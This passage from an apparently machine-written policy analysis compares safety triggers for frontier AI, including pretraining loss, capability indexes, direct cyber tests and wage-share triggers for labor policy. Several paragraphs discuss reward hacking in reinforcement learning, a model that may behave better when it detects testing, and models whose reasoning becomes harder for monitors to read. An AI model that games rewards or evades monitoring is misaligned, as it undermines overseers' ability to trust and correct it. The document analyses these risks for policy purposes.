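A safety threshold based on loss would have given little warning from 2023 to 2025, when reasoning models made large gains, and a strong warning in 2026, when the indexes showed no matching break in trend.

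### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and giving three reasons not to rely on loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't capture what models learn later, from reinforcement learning. He compared models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
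| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so their figures are not comparable. Within OpenAI's series, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

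Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on capability. A model with a low loss is probably at least fairly capable, but one with a high loss may be capable too. A safety limit needs the opposite guarantee, that models within it can't do much harm.

OpenAI's direct tests did not place o3 at the High level for any danger, so the o3 example is less damaging to the case for a limit on loss than it looks. The limit would have let through a more capable model, but by OpenAI's standard that model was not yet dangerous enough to need the extra safeguards.

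Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse. It could change how it ends the training run, or train the model partly for another goal, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. A company could lower an index score only by selling a worse model or lying about it, and an auditor could catch the lie.

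Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. It would be harder to notice a model that gives a probability of one in a million to a harmless token that makes up a thousandth of the test text. Since −ln(0.000001) is about 13.8, this alone adds almost 0.014 to the average loss. Larsen and colleagues think that auditors would probably catch the crudest tricks, but that it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

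Kaplan probably overstates how hard it is to game an index. A company could test its model with short answers, few tools or poor prompts, and still sell customers the full version. His comparison shows how much the settings matter, because he reports Claude models' scores at their best internal settings but OpenAI models' at public ones. An auditor would need to choose the settings as well as check the results.

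The third objection is that a cap on pretraining might lead companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be more dangerous. If a training task rewards the wrong thing, intense practice can teach a model to chase rewards instead of doing what people want. Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks. As evidence, Kaplan published results from automated checks for misaligned behavior (lower scores are better) for four models that went through later training at about the same time.

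| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but the evidence is weak. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting when it was being tested, so some of its good behavior may have been a response to being tested. Kaplan calls the result preliminary.

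Stronger pretraining has its own danger. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki warns that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve too. Neither company has published evidence that settles which danger is greater.

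It also matters how far companies could get with reinforcement learning alone. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing when a model is answering takes 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning. If he is right, companies could not use reinforcement learning to get around a cap for long. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Both could be right if only a small further improvement is needed.

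### What to limit instead

Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to a rule based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The two companies' positions are closer than they seem. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved.

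This set of measures covers several of the gaps in the table of triggers. Loss can be measured before later training starts, and the index reflects what later training adds. A test of evading monitors addresses a specific danger that neither loss nor the index would show. AI research is the one area where an economic measure works as a safety trigger, because the share of that work that AI leads is part of the danger. But a company would still have to decide what to do when the measures conflict, as loss and the indexes did in 2026.

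Independent testers would make some of these measurements. Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them among five principles for legislation, along with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. Anthropic also supports a waiting period after training, during which a company would not use a new model for research on AI capabilities. This would give evaluators time to finish their tests before the model could speed up work on the next one.

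Larsen and colleagues warn that researchers can keep finding better training methods while a cap stops anyone from using them. If the cap then ends or someone steals the methods, capabilities could jump, and better measurement would not solve this problem. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party enforced it, but they point out that Pachocki's proposal doesn't say who that would be.

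One alternative doesn't require measuring capability. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to limit the share of their computing power that goes to capabilities research. Companies would report how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. A company couldn't evade the cap by making its models look weak, but it could label capabilities research as something else. The cap would also slow harmless and dangerous research equally.

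In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what "pacing" means in practice and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one.

### What each trigger would have shown in April 2026

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good test case because the company was responding to a real danger, and enough figures are now public to reconstruct most of the measures' readings.

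| Trigger | Reading for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Wage share | At most 0.23 points higher, even if the model could do all the work of US security analysts |
| Ability battery | No published score, and no points for programming in any case |
| Training compute | Unknown, possibly below California's line |
| Market reach | Few users, because Anthropic limited access |
| Pretraining loss | 0.250, compared with 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 |
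| Anthropic's capability index | 5.8 points above trend, or about five months ahead |
| Direct cyber tests | A large advance in exploiting known flaws |

Loss could have been the first warning, since Anthropic could measure it before the model's later training. It had not changed between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so a fall of 0.029 would have been noticeable. But only Anthropic knew the figure until December, and nobody could have told from it that the danger was hacking. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, had the same loss as Mythos Preview. A limit based on loss would have treated the two models alike, although Anthropic restricted one and sold the other to the public.

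The index reading would have depended on whose progress the trigger tracked. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the industry's best score began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. A trigger that tracked the industry's best score would have missed much of Anthropic's acceleration until its models took the lead, whereas a separate trigger for each company could have caught it sooner.

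nostalgebraist suspects that both companies gained from the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. If so, a trigger meant to detect AI speeding up AI research could have gone off for an ordinary improvement in training.

The reading also depends on how one draws the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another commenter interprets the later data as a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. On that interpretation, a rule that required a doubled pace would not have been triggered, even though the jump itself warranted action.

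The direct tests identified the danger, but no written rule required Anthropic to act on them, since even its July policy had no cyber threshold. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and had already acted on it with GPT-5.4 in March. A direct test is the only trigger in the table that would have shown a developer in April which abilities to keep out of general release.

A threshold on loss or the index could still have automatically triggered a full round of cyber tests earlier, giving Anthropic more time to warn the organizations whose software was at risk. Direct tests may also need to be supplemented by these measures more in future, because Kinniment and colleagues find that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

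### Triggers for labor policy

A government might also want AI progress to trigger help for workers, such as longer unemployment payments or money for retraining. The wage share is much better suited to this. One person can do great harm with a hacking tool, so a safety trigger has to work before release. Jobs and pay usually change only after many employers have adopted a system, which leaves time to collect data on tasks, use and wages.

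Errors also cost less. If a retraining program starts a year too early, the government wastes some money, and it can stop the program.

A threshold based on wage share alone would still cause many false alarms, because AI may be able to do work that employers still pay people to do. A sensible rule would add a second condition based on what has happened to workers. The Extended Benefits program in US unemployment insurance already combines conditions in a similar way. One of its triggers requires a state's insured unemployment rate to be at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent higher than in the same period of the previous two years.

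Suppose a government offers retraining pay when AI can do at least half of an occupation's work, weighted by pay in a base year, and the occupation's total pay has fallen by at least 5 percent in a year. The figures below are invented.

| Occupation | Work AI could do | Change in total pay | Retraining pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 60% | −8% | Yes |
| Medical imaging staff | 60% | +3% | No |
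| Roofers | 5% | −8% | No |

Lower costs have brought the imaging centers more patients, so their staff don't need help. The roofers may need help, but the cause is a slump in building, which calls for a different policy. The rule uses base-year pay so that the bookkeepers don't lose help just because AI has cut the pay for the tasks it can do.

The rule would still depend on which model rates the tasks, because an occupation could meet a 50 percent threshold under one model's ratings but not another's. A government could instead offer help to the most exposed fifth of occupations whose pay is falling, since raters agree more about rankings than about levels. Rankings are also uncertain near the top, so people in occupations close to the cutoff should be able to appeal.

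Using the same wage share to control the release of AI models would work badly. A limit of 20 percent would block Ledger, the model in the earlier example that does office work reliably, but not Polymath, which would be more useful to an attacker who can discard its failed attempts. A government that wanted to protect clerks from Ledger would do better to tax its use or support the clerks than to classify it as dangerous.
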